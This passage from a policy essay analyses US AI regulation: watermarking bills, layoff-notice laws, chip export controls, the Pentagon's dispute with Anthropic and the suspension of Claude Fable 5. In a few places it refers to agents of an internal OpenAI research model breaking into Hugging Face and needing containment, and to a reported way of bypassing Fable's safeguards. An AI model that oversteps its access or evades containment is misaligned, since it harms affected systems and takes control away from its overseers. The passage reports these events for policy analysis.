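Article 50 can also require a political campaign to disclose that its video is a deepfake. For obviously satirical or artistic work, a notice that does not spoil the work is enough. American courts have objected to compulsory labels on political parody even when a law makes a similar allowance. California's legislators seem to have had this problem in mind, because SB 942 makes only the hidden label compulsory and lets the user decide whether to add the visible one.

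### OpenAI's two positions in August 2024

AB 853 revived parts of an earlier California bill, AB 3211, which would have required AI companies to watermark their output and large platforms to label it. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote both bills. In August 2024, AB 3211 was before the state senate at the same time as SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener on catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down.

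On August 21, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047. He argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the national security risks of frontier models. Within days, Reuters reported on a letter from Kwon to Wicks supporting AB 3211. He wrote that standards could help people understand where content came from, and that this was especially important in an election year.

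The two letters suggest that OpenAI preferred rules on its output to rules on its development work. An obvious explanation is that the output rules would have been easier for it to comply with. The company had been adding C2PA metadata to its images since February and had joined the coalition's steering committee in May, so AB 3211 would have required competitors to do what OpenAI had largely started doing. SB 1047, by contrast, would have given outsiders a say in how OpenAI built its next model.

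OpenAI was less enthusiastic about watermarks that might drive away customers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same month that the company had built a text watermark for ChatGPT but held it back for about a year. In one survey, nearly a third of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI also said a watermark might unfairly harm people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

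Kwon's argument about federal authority is also serious. States have long experience with consumer labels and elections but very little with biological weapons, so someone can consistently accept one state bill and oppose the other. Wiener answered that Congress had not acted and that the letter did not criticize any particular provision of his bill.

One company's letters are weak evidence of a whole industry's views. A trade group whose members include Microsoft and Adobe opposed AB 3211 in April, but both companies supported the bill after amendments. Musk, who owned an AI company, endorsed SB 1047 on August 26. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain.

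The letters are even weaker evidence that the watermarking bill, AB 3211, displaced the frontier bill, SB 1047. AB 3211 cleared the Assembly 62 to 0 but never got a final vote in the Senate, while SB 1047 passed both chambers before the governor vetoed it. If legislators had used AB 3211 as a substitute, it should have passed and SB 1047 should have failed. The legislature also passed SB 942 that summer, so it could approve a marking bill and a frontier bill in the same few weeks. It did so again in 2025 with AB 853 and a milder frontier law, and the governor signed both.

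A trade could still have taken place in private. A governor who has signed several AI bills may find it easier to veto another, and can point to them when critics accuse him of doing nothing. Showing that this happened in 2024 would require evidence such as a lawmaker who changed sides after securing a watermarking bill, or records showing that the governor's office treated the bills as alternatives. OpenAI's letters show which bill the company wanted, but not what it would have taken to change a vote.

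### What a mark can tell an official

A watermark records where a piece of content came from, but not what else the system can do. A model that can design a dangerous virus and one that cannot may put identical watermarks on their images. To find out whether a model has this ability, officials need tests in which experts try hard to draw it out, preferably before anyone outside the company can use the model.

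California's law would have had no effect on the break-in at Hugging Face. It applies to generators open to the public, and OpenAI's research model was internal. The agents also worked mostly through code and commands, which the law does not cover. Even if it did, watermarking them would have been difficult, because a watermark requires the model to have several possible next words to choose from, and code usually allows few.

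Marks are more useful to an official who is investigating a particular fake. California's hidden mark identifies the system and its version, so an investigator with a copy of a forged recording could learn which company to approach. If the company kept records linking the identifier to an account, a subpoena might produce the user's name. That could have led investigators in New Hampshire from the recording to the magician. Signed metadata from cameras could help in the reverse case, when a politician dismisses a genuine recording as AI-generated. In either case, a missing mark proves nothing, since people can remove marks or use a model that never adds them.

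Text watermarks may also help developers protect their models from copying. Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta found in 2024 that a model trained on another model's watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark. They could detect these traces with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the training text was watermarked. A developer could use this to show that a rival had trained on its model's answers without permission. Watermarks would help much less against a thief who copied the weights, because the software that adds this kind of watermark runs alongside the model and the thief could switch it off.

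The part of AB 853 closest to frontier oversight is its rule for sites that offer models for download, such as Hugging Face. From January 2027, these sites must not knowingly offer an image, video or audio generator that fails to mark its output. The law will then give California a legal ground to object to the release of a model's weights, but only because a watermark is missing. It would give the state no ground to object to a model that marks its output properly but could help someone plan a cyberattack.

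## Job loss: labor departments and notice rules

When officials describe AI as a threat to jobs, they mostly regulate the companies that buy AI systems, because labor law deals with employers and their workers. Watermarking laws, by contrast, apply mainly to the companies that make the systems. Officials' usual tools for job loss are layoff notices, surveys, limits on automated management and money for retraining. Taxes come up less often. Several of these tools are decades old, and legislators have adapted them by adding questions about AI.

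### The WARN Act and New York's checkbox

Congress passed the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act in 1988, when factory closings were the main concern. It requires employers with at least 100 employees, generally not counting part-time workers, to give 60 days' written notice before a plant closing or mass layoff. A plant closing is covered if at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. A mass layoff is covered if it affects at least 50 workers who make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or at least 500 workers whatever their share. Employers must notify the workers or their union, the state and the local government, but they don't have to give a reason for the layoffs.

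The Department of Labor cannot enforce the WARN Act. Workers, unions or local governments have to sue, and an employer that gave no notice may owe each worker up to 60 days of back pay and benefits.

Some states have stricter versions. New York's covers employers with 50 or more employees and layoffs of as few as 25 people, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. Employers there must file notice at least 90 days ahead (Entrepreneur). In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labor department to collect more information, and in March the department added a question about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer answers by marking a checkbox and must then name the technology (National Law Review, 2026).

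New York's layoff notice form has a checkbox for job losses caused by technology or automation, and no employer marked it in the first year. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which both use AI in their operations.

AI may not have caused large layoffs in New York by then, but employers also had reasons to leave the box empty. Marking it invites bad publicity, most layoffs have several causes, and an outsider can rarely prove the answer wrong. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly cites reports that employers increasingly name AI as a reason for cutting staff. If companies say this in public but not on the form, the form is a poor measure of layoffs caused by AI. It also misses jobs that disappear because a company stops hiring. A New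 York State Senate bill would write the disclosure into law, but that alone would not solve either problem.

### Reports, a retraining fund and a commission

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would count some of the jobs that layoff notices miss. Every quarter, publicly traded companies and federal agencies would tell the Secretary of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacant positions they had decided not to fill. The Secretary would decide which private companies also had to report, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results. Employers would still judge for themselves whether a layoff was "substantially due" to AI, and the bill has no penalty for a false or missing report.

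In the announcement from Sen. Warner's office (2025), Hawley said experts projected that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. He did not name the experts, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given the same range in May 2025. The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. A House version, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), followed in June 2026.

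Another of Warner's bills would create a workforce fund, which Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes as part of his July 2026 package. Under that bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), owners of AI data centers would lose a tax break called bonus depreciation. The Treasury would transfer the extra revenue to the fund for five years, though Congress would have to approve the spending. The money would pay for training, better labor statistics and grants to employers that keep or redeploy workers. Workers would not have to prove that AI cost them their jobs, which avoids the problem with New York's checkbox.

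Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment from its taxable profit in the first year. Suppose a profitable company spends $10 billion on servers. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, the full deduction saves it $2.1 billion that year. The ordinary schedule for computers allows a first-year deduction of only 20 percent, which saves $420 million. Under Warner's bill, the company would therefore pay $1.68 billion more in the first year but recover it through deductions over the next five. Meanwhile, it would lose the use of that money. If it could have earned 8 percent a year, the loss would be worth about $260 million, or 2.6 percent of the purchase, which would be unlikely to stop anyone from training a model.

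In March, Warner and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also proposed the U.S. Senate's *Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026* (2026), which would create a commission to study the subject. Congressional leaders would appoint its ten voting members, who could subpoena witnesses and documents. The commission would publish employment and revenue forecasts after seven months, and recommendations on retraining, unemployment insurance and taxes after thirteen. The bill is mainly about work but also covers energy, manufacturing and autonomous vehicles, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. *Rep. Obernolte, Rep. Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare American Workers* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, announced a House version in April. Obernolte also sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

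In November, Crowell & Moring listed the fund and the commission as likely priorities for the next Congress. The firm also cited an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Such concern may help a bill that would take a tax break away from data centers. But these bills, too, will expire in January unless the current Congress passes them.

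### California's two "No Robo Bosses" bills

California has gone further and regulated how employers use AI to manage people. State Senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed the legislature in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also worried that the bill's limits on using customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good workers, and he wanted to see how the state's forthcoming privacy rules worked.

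McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, which his office says passed the Senate 28 to 10 and the Assembly 53 to 14. Newsom signed it on September 30. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) compares the two bills.

| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 (signed 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and job assignments | Mainly discipline and termination |
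| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice | Usually before the employer uses the system | After a decision that relied primarily on the system |
| Human review | Required for discipline and termination | Required for discipline and termination |

SB 947 bars an employer from firing or disciplining someone based solely on the output of an automated system. If the employer relies primarily on the output, a person must corroborate it with other evidence. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. The employer cannot use that output to fire the employee if their file shows protected leave.

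California's No Robo Bosses Act takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it. The law gives none of them power over the company that built the software. McNerney kept the human review that was central to SB 7 but gave up much of the advance notice, which Newsom had criticized most.

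### A firm replaces 120 workers

Suppose a publicly traded insurer has 300 full-time employees at one site, 120 of whom process claims. It licenses an AI system from a frontier developer and dismisses all 120 in the same month. Its duties would depend on which state the site is in and on whether Congress passes the pending bills.

| Rule | What the insurer must do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
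| Federal WARN Act | Give 60 days' notice, without a reason | Nothing |
| New York's WARN law | Give 90 days' notice, say whether automation contributed and, if so, name the technology | Nothing |
| California's WARN law with SB 951, from January 2027 | Give 60 days' notice of a "technology displacement", listing the jobs affected, the functions automated and the type of technology | Nothing |
| SB 947, from July 2027 | Nothing, unless software helped choose whom to dismiss | Nothing |
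| Job Impacts Clarity Act (pending) | Report the 120 layoffs to the Labor Department | Nothing about these layoffs; report on its own staff if covered |
| Workforce fund (pending) | Nothing, unless it wants a grant; then submit a plan for its workers | Pay more tax at first if it owns an AI data center |
| Economy commission (pending) | Answer a subpoena if it receives one | Answer a subpoena if it receives one |

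If the insurer gave none of the 60 days' notice required by the federal act, and each worker earned $1,000 a week, it could owe about $1 million in back pay, plus benefits. But it can avoid this by giving notice, and none of these rules stops it from replacing the workers.

Small changes in the facts can also remove the duty to give notice. If the site had 400 employees, the 120 would be only 30 percent, less than the one-third needed for a mass layoff. The insurer would then owe federal notice only if closing the claims department counted as a plant closing, which is possible because the act also covers "operating units" within a site. California has no one-third test. If the insurer instead did not replace people who left, it would owe no layoff notice anywhere, though the Clarity Act would require it to report the unfilled positions.

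According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), earlier versions of the California bill would have required employers to notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring. The notice would have named whoever developed, sold or leased the system, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators dropped this requirement, along with a right for displaced workers to bid first on other jobs at larger employers. Officials could have used the notices to learn whose models were replacing workers, but not how the developers tested those models or protected their weights.

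### Frontier developers as employers and taxpayers

Labor policy can reach frontier development because frontier developers are employers, and labor law applies to them whether or not they have released a product.

The Clarity Act, for example, would require Anthropic to report jobs it had left unfilled because of AI if the company completes its planned stock market listing. If Anthropic reported that it had stopped hiring junior researchers because its models did their work, officials would have a public sign of how far it had automated its own research. But there could easily be no such report, since a fast-growing company may automate much of its work and still hire more people.

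Protection for whistleblowers is more promising. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, added protections to the state's Labor Code for employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. An OpenAI employee with those duties who disagreed with the decision to continue the evaluation in June 2026 might have used this protection, but would have needed reasonable cause to believe the danger was that serious. The early evidence may not have supported that belief. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would let employees across the country take retaliation complaints to the Secretary of Labor. The Labor Department would then have a role in disputes about training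 and internal use, though only after someone inside the company had spoken up.

Taxes could also affect development, depending on what they apply to. In 2025 Amodei suggested that the government might take about 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. Under such a tax, a developer would owe nothing for a model it kept internal. A tax on computing would cover training and internal use, and developers would have to measure and report how much computing they used. The government could then learn of a large training run before any product existed. But federal law generally keeps tax returns confidential, so the officials responsible for AI safety might never see the figures without a new exception.

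Warner's bill would tax AI data centers. Its stated purpose includes raising money from infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly". It defines an AI data center as one that has at least one graphics processor and devotes at least 20 percent of its use to AI. The tax would therefore treat a company training a dangerous model the same as one running a customer service chatbot. Many developers also rent computing power, so the data center's owner would pay the tax and might pass the cost on to them.

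### What unions have asked for

Unions can bargain for limits that legislatures have not passed. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won restrictions on how film studios use AI to write scripts. That contract binds the studios but not the companies that build the models. When the American Federation of Teachers dealt with developers directly in 2025, it got $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy to train teachers in AI. The money may help teachers, but it gives the union no say over how the companies develop models.

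The clearest union position on a frontier bill came from SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors. In September 2024 it urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, the catastrophic risk bill that OpenAI opposed. It also backed two bills that month to protect performers from unauthorized digital copies. Newsom signed those two at the union's headquarters and vetoed SB 1047 twelve days later. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed a 2025 proposal in Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its opposition helped protect state frontier laws, but the federation mainly wanted to keep state protections for workers.

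Unions appear to have been much less active on the federal frontier bills of 2026 than on workplace bills. The California Federation of Labor Unions, with 1,300 member unions, sponsored SB 947 and pushed for SB 951. After Newsom signed the workplace bills, its president, Lorena Gonzalez, praised them for ensuring human oversight, limiting surveillance and putting workers first. Human oversight is also a central aim of frontier bills, so the federation might support one. But its members would gain more directly from reviving the rules cut from SB 951, and a governor or legislative leader who wanted their support could offer those rules instead.

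## National security: export controls, defense powers and testing institutes

Officials who treat AI as a security matter have powers that labor departments and attorneys general lack. They can forbid transfers, keep their reasons secret and act before anyone is hurt. Congress designed most of these powers to keep technology from foreign rivals or to supply the armed forces. In 2026 the Trump administration used them against an American developer, Anthropic, in two disputes. In one of them, it wanted the company to put fewer limits on its model.

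### How the Commerce Department licenses chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone exports "dual-use" items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. For some destinations BIS applies a "presumption of denial", so it is unlikely to approve an application.

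For AI chips, the main test is computing power. BIS first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, with a rule that depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia then made slower-connecting versions for the Chinese market. A year later BIS replaced that criterion with performance density, which relates a chip's power to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The basic measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

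TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Since 2023, exporters have needed a US license to ship any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China.

### The diffusion rule and its control on model weights

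In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended this system to most of the world with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries could buy unlimited advanced chips. China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Every other country got a default allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, which it could double by giving the United States security commitments.

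The rule also covered trained models for the first time. A developer would need a license to send a closed model's weights to any country if training the model took at least 10²⁶ operations. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) notes that BIS would presume denial of license applications for countries outside a list of allies.

The rule exempted published weights, since anyone could already download them. It also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the largest published model, so the threshold would have risen as open models grew. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria.

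This control would have let BIS regulate where a developer sent its weights, but not how the developer trained the model or used it within the United States. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying that the rule stifled American innovation. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

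### Chips that China can buy and chips it can rent

The administration then loosened the older controls too. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip about as fast as the H100 but with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report, based on licensing records, that by May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Tencent and Alibaba are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

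Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it from data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The 2023 rules barred exports of chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rules did not specify whether this covered a data center that kept the chips and sold a Chinese company time on them.

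On November 16, BIS released an interim rule to stop this. Under the rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s. The formula above gives 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760.

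That is a low threshold. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 750 such chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers far more than the training of frontier models. It also seems inconsistent with the approvals, since the same department had licensed 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers and now wanted to review the rental of 751.

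Exporters must now investigate a data center's customers and who owns them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data center won't provide this information, its refusal is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that file reports. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos.

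BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. It now says the ban has existed since 2023, but it used to advise companies that renting out computing power was a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over such rentals. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Neither body runs the export licensing system, so they needed BIS to publish the rule.

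Congress may go further in the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2027, which legislators treat as must-pass every year. Lau and colleagues list four chip bills that lawmakers want to attach to it: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or letting it use them remotely. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify a chip's location. Support grew in November after a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Speaker Mike Johnson backs adding chip restrictions, and Hakeem Jeffries has called for "ironclad export control" in the bill, according to Parks (2026), in *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad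 export control’ with Jensen Huang back*.

These rules and bills govern who obtains computing power or chipmaking machines. A developer in Texas can buy 100,000 chips, train a model for six months and use it to run its own automated agents without telling BIS anything about the work. Slowing a Chinese competitor also does not make an American developer's sandbox more secure. Chip controls can still contribute to safety, because they limit how many companies can train dangerous models, and officials will learn from the new customer checks where large amounts of computing power are.

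### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to ask American developers about AI training. This Korean War law is best known for letting the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones, but it also lets the government demand information from companies to assess the industries that national defense depends on. The Bureau of Industry and Security had used that power for decades to survey industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors.

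Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, applied it to AI. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies that were developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the Commerce Department about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from interference
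- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model

Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

These duties applied once a company planned to train a model, whether or not it had a product or customers. They covered training, the security of weights and testing, three of the five points in a developer's work that frontier oversight has to cover. They covered internal use only indirectly and hardly covered incidents. The order also gave nobody the power to stop anything, and a company that found poor security or an alarming test result met its duty by reporting it.

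Critics argued that Congress wrote the act to help the government supply the military, not to supervise a commercial technology. The administration could answer that it was only collecting information, as the act allows, and that a model able to help design a weapon plainly concerns national defense. No court settled the question. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finished its rule. The duty lasted less than 15 months and ended without a vote in Congress.

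### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Production Act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply an AI model without the company's usual restrictions.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the relationship broke down. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control such weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance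 that existing law did not anticipate.

Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, met Amodei on February 24. He called the company's concerns understandable but said no vendor would hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could do no business with it.

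The government made a serious argument that elected leaders and the officers they appoint decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a supplier with its own rules could withdraw its help during a war. The Pentagon also said it could not trust Anthropic to leave its models intact. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company and that Anthropic had offered to help it switch. Anthropic objected to the government punishing it for its views.

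Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models after delivering them. Lin also noted that the government had treated the company as essential to national security when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but as a danger when it applied the label.

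On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk. The judges accepted that Anthropic had good intentions. But they held that what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

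The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Other agencies may still buy it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The two courts also described the technology differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot see or change how the Pentagon uses a delivered model, so the limits exist only in the contract. The appeals court relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Both descriptions can be true, since training shapes a model before delivery. But the appeals court's reasoning could be used against any developer that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a pathogen. The Pentagon would presumably object only to refusals of lawful military work, but a developer that wants defense contracts now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models.

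The Pentagon used its power as a customer to seek control over what Claude would do for the military. None of the powers in this dispute let the government examine how Claude was trained.

### The legal basis for suspending Fable 5

The administration's other action against Anthropic came on June 12, 2026, shortly after the company released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but it has more safeguards and is meant for a much wider public. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national could access either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers that night.

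The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Testers from the American and British governments and from private organizations had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before release. According to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), an unnamed official told Axios that the administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined.

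The suspension was based on export control law, not the Defense Production Act or the supply chain laws. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cites two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS inform a particular company that it needs a license because an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. Lawfare explains that it takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires. Just Security notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

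Neither provision clearly covers what Lutnick did. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries and military intelligence, while the letter applied to every foreigner. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user in Canada types a question and gets an answer but never receives the weights or the source code. BIS told companies in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The diffusion rule might have supplied a category for the model's weights, but the administration had abandoned that rule a year earlier.

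Commerce's best reply involves distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. If enough access lets a foreign company reproduce the model, then access is a slow way of exporting it. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies use distillation. But the argument is weaker because the regulations don't count giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item. The letter did not include that argument or name any such item.

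An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later Commerce let selected "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that the customer then dropped its suit. No judge ruled on Lutnick's claim of authority, so he or a successor could make it again.

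The episode seems to have influenced other developers. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed without an order. Such a request is hard to refuse when a competitor has just lost its best model for more than two weeks.

An export letter can restrict work inside a company, but only by limiting what foreign staff may do. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, so barring them from using a model could badly disrupt its development. American employees and the automated agents they run could continue as before. If Commerce had known in early July what OpenAI's agents were doing, such a letter could have barred some engineers from using the research model, possibly including people trying to contain it.

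### Two testing institutes and their new names

Officials need people who can measure what a model can do. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
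| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech as subjects | "Safety" as the stated mission, along with risks to individual rights |
| Kept | Tests of frontier models; research on loss of control | Voluntary testing agreements; work on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| Added | A team on criminal misuse, run with the Home Office, covering fraud and child abuse images | Tests of foreign models for backdoors and covert influence; opposition to foreign rules that burden American companies |
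| Power to compel a developer | None | None |

The British change was the smaller of the two because the old institute already spent much of its effort on weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape control. The government mostly removed the subjects it considered a distraction. The institute still studies loss of control, although "security" usually suggests an enemy rather than an accident.

The American institute took on a different purpose. Its 2024 strategy had listed risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. When Lutnick renamed it, he complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. One of the renamed center's first published evaluations, in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found the Chinese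 models less capable and less secure. That comparison is useful to an agency deciding what software to buy, but it doesn't establish whether the American models are safe enough.

Both institutes depend on developers to grant them access, though a bill such as the FRONTIER Act could back the American center's work with legal duties. Engineers may speak more freely to testers who can't punish them. But when access is voluntary, a developer can withhold its riskiest internal model, and an institute that publishes harsh results risks losing access the next time. Testing before release also did not prevent the suspension in the Fable case. Government testers had examined the model's safeguards, but Lutnick suspended it three days after launch over a technique that someone outside the testing program had found.

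### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. The name follows Executive Order 14434, which he had signed five days earlier. The order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, so he has more experience with company disclosures than most intelligence chiefs. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* lists the other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memorandum that justified designating the company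 a supply chain risk.

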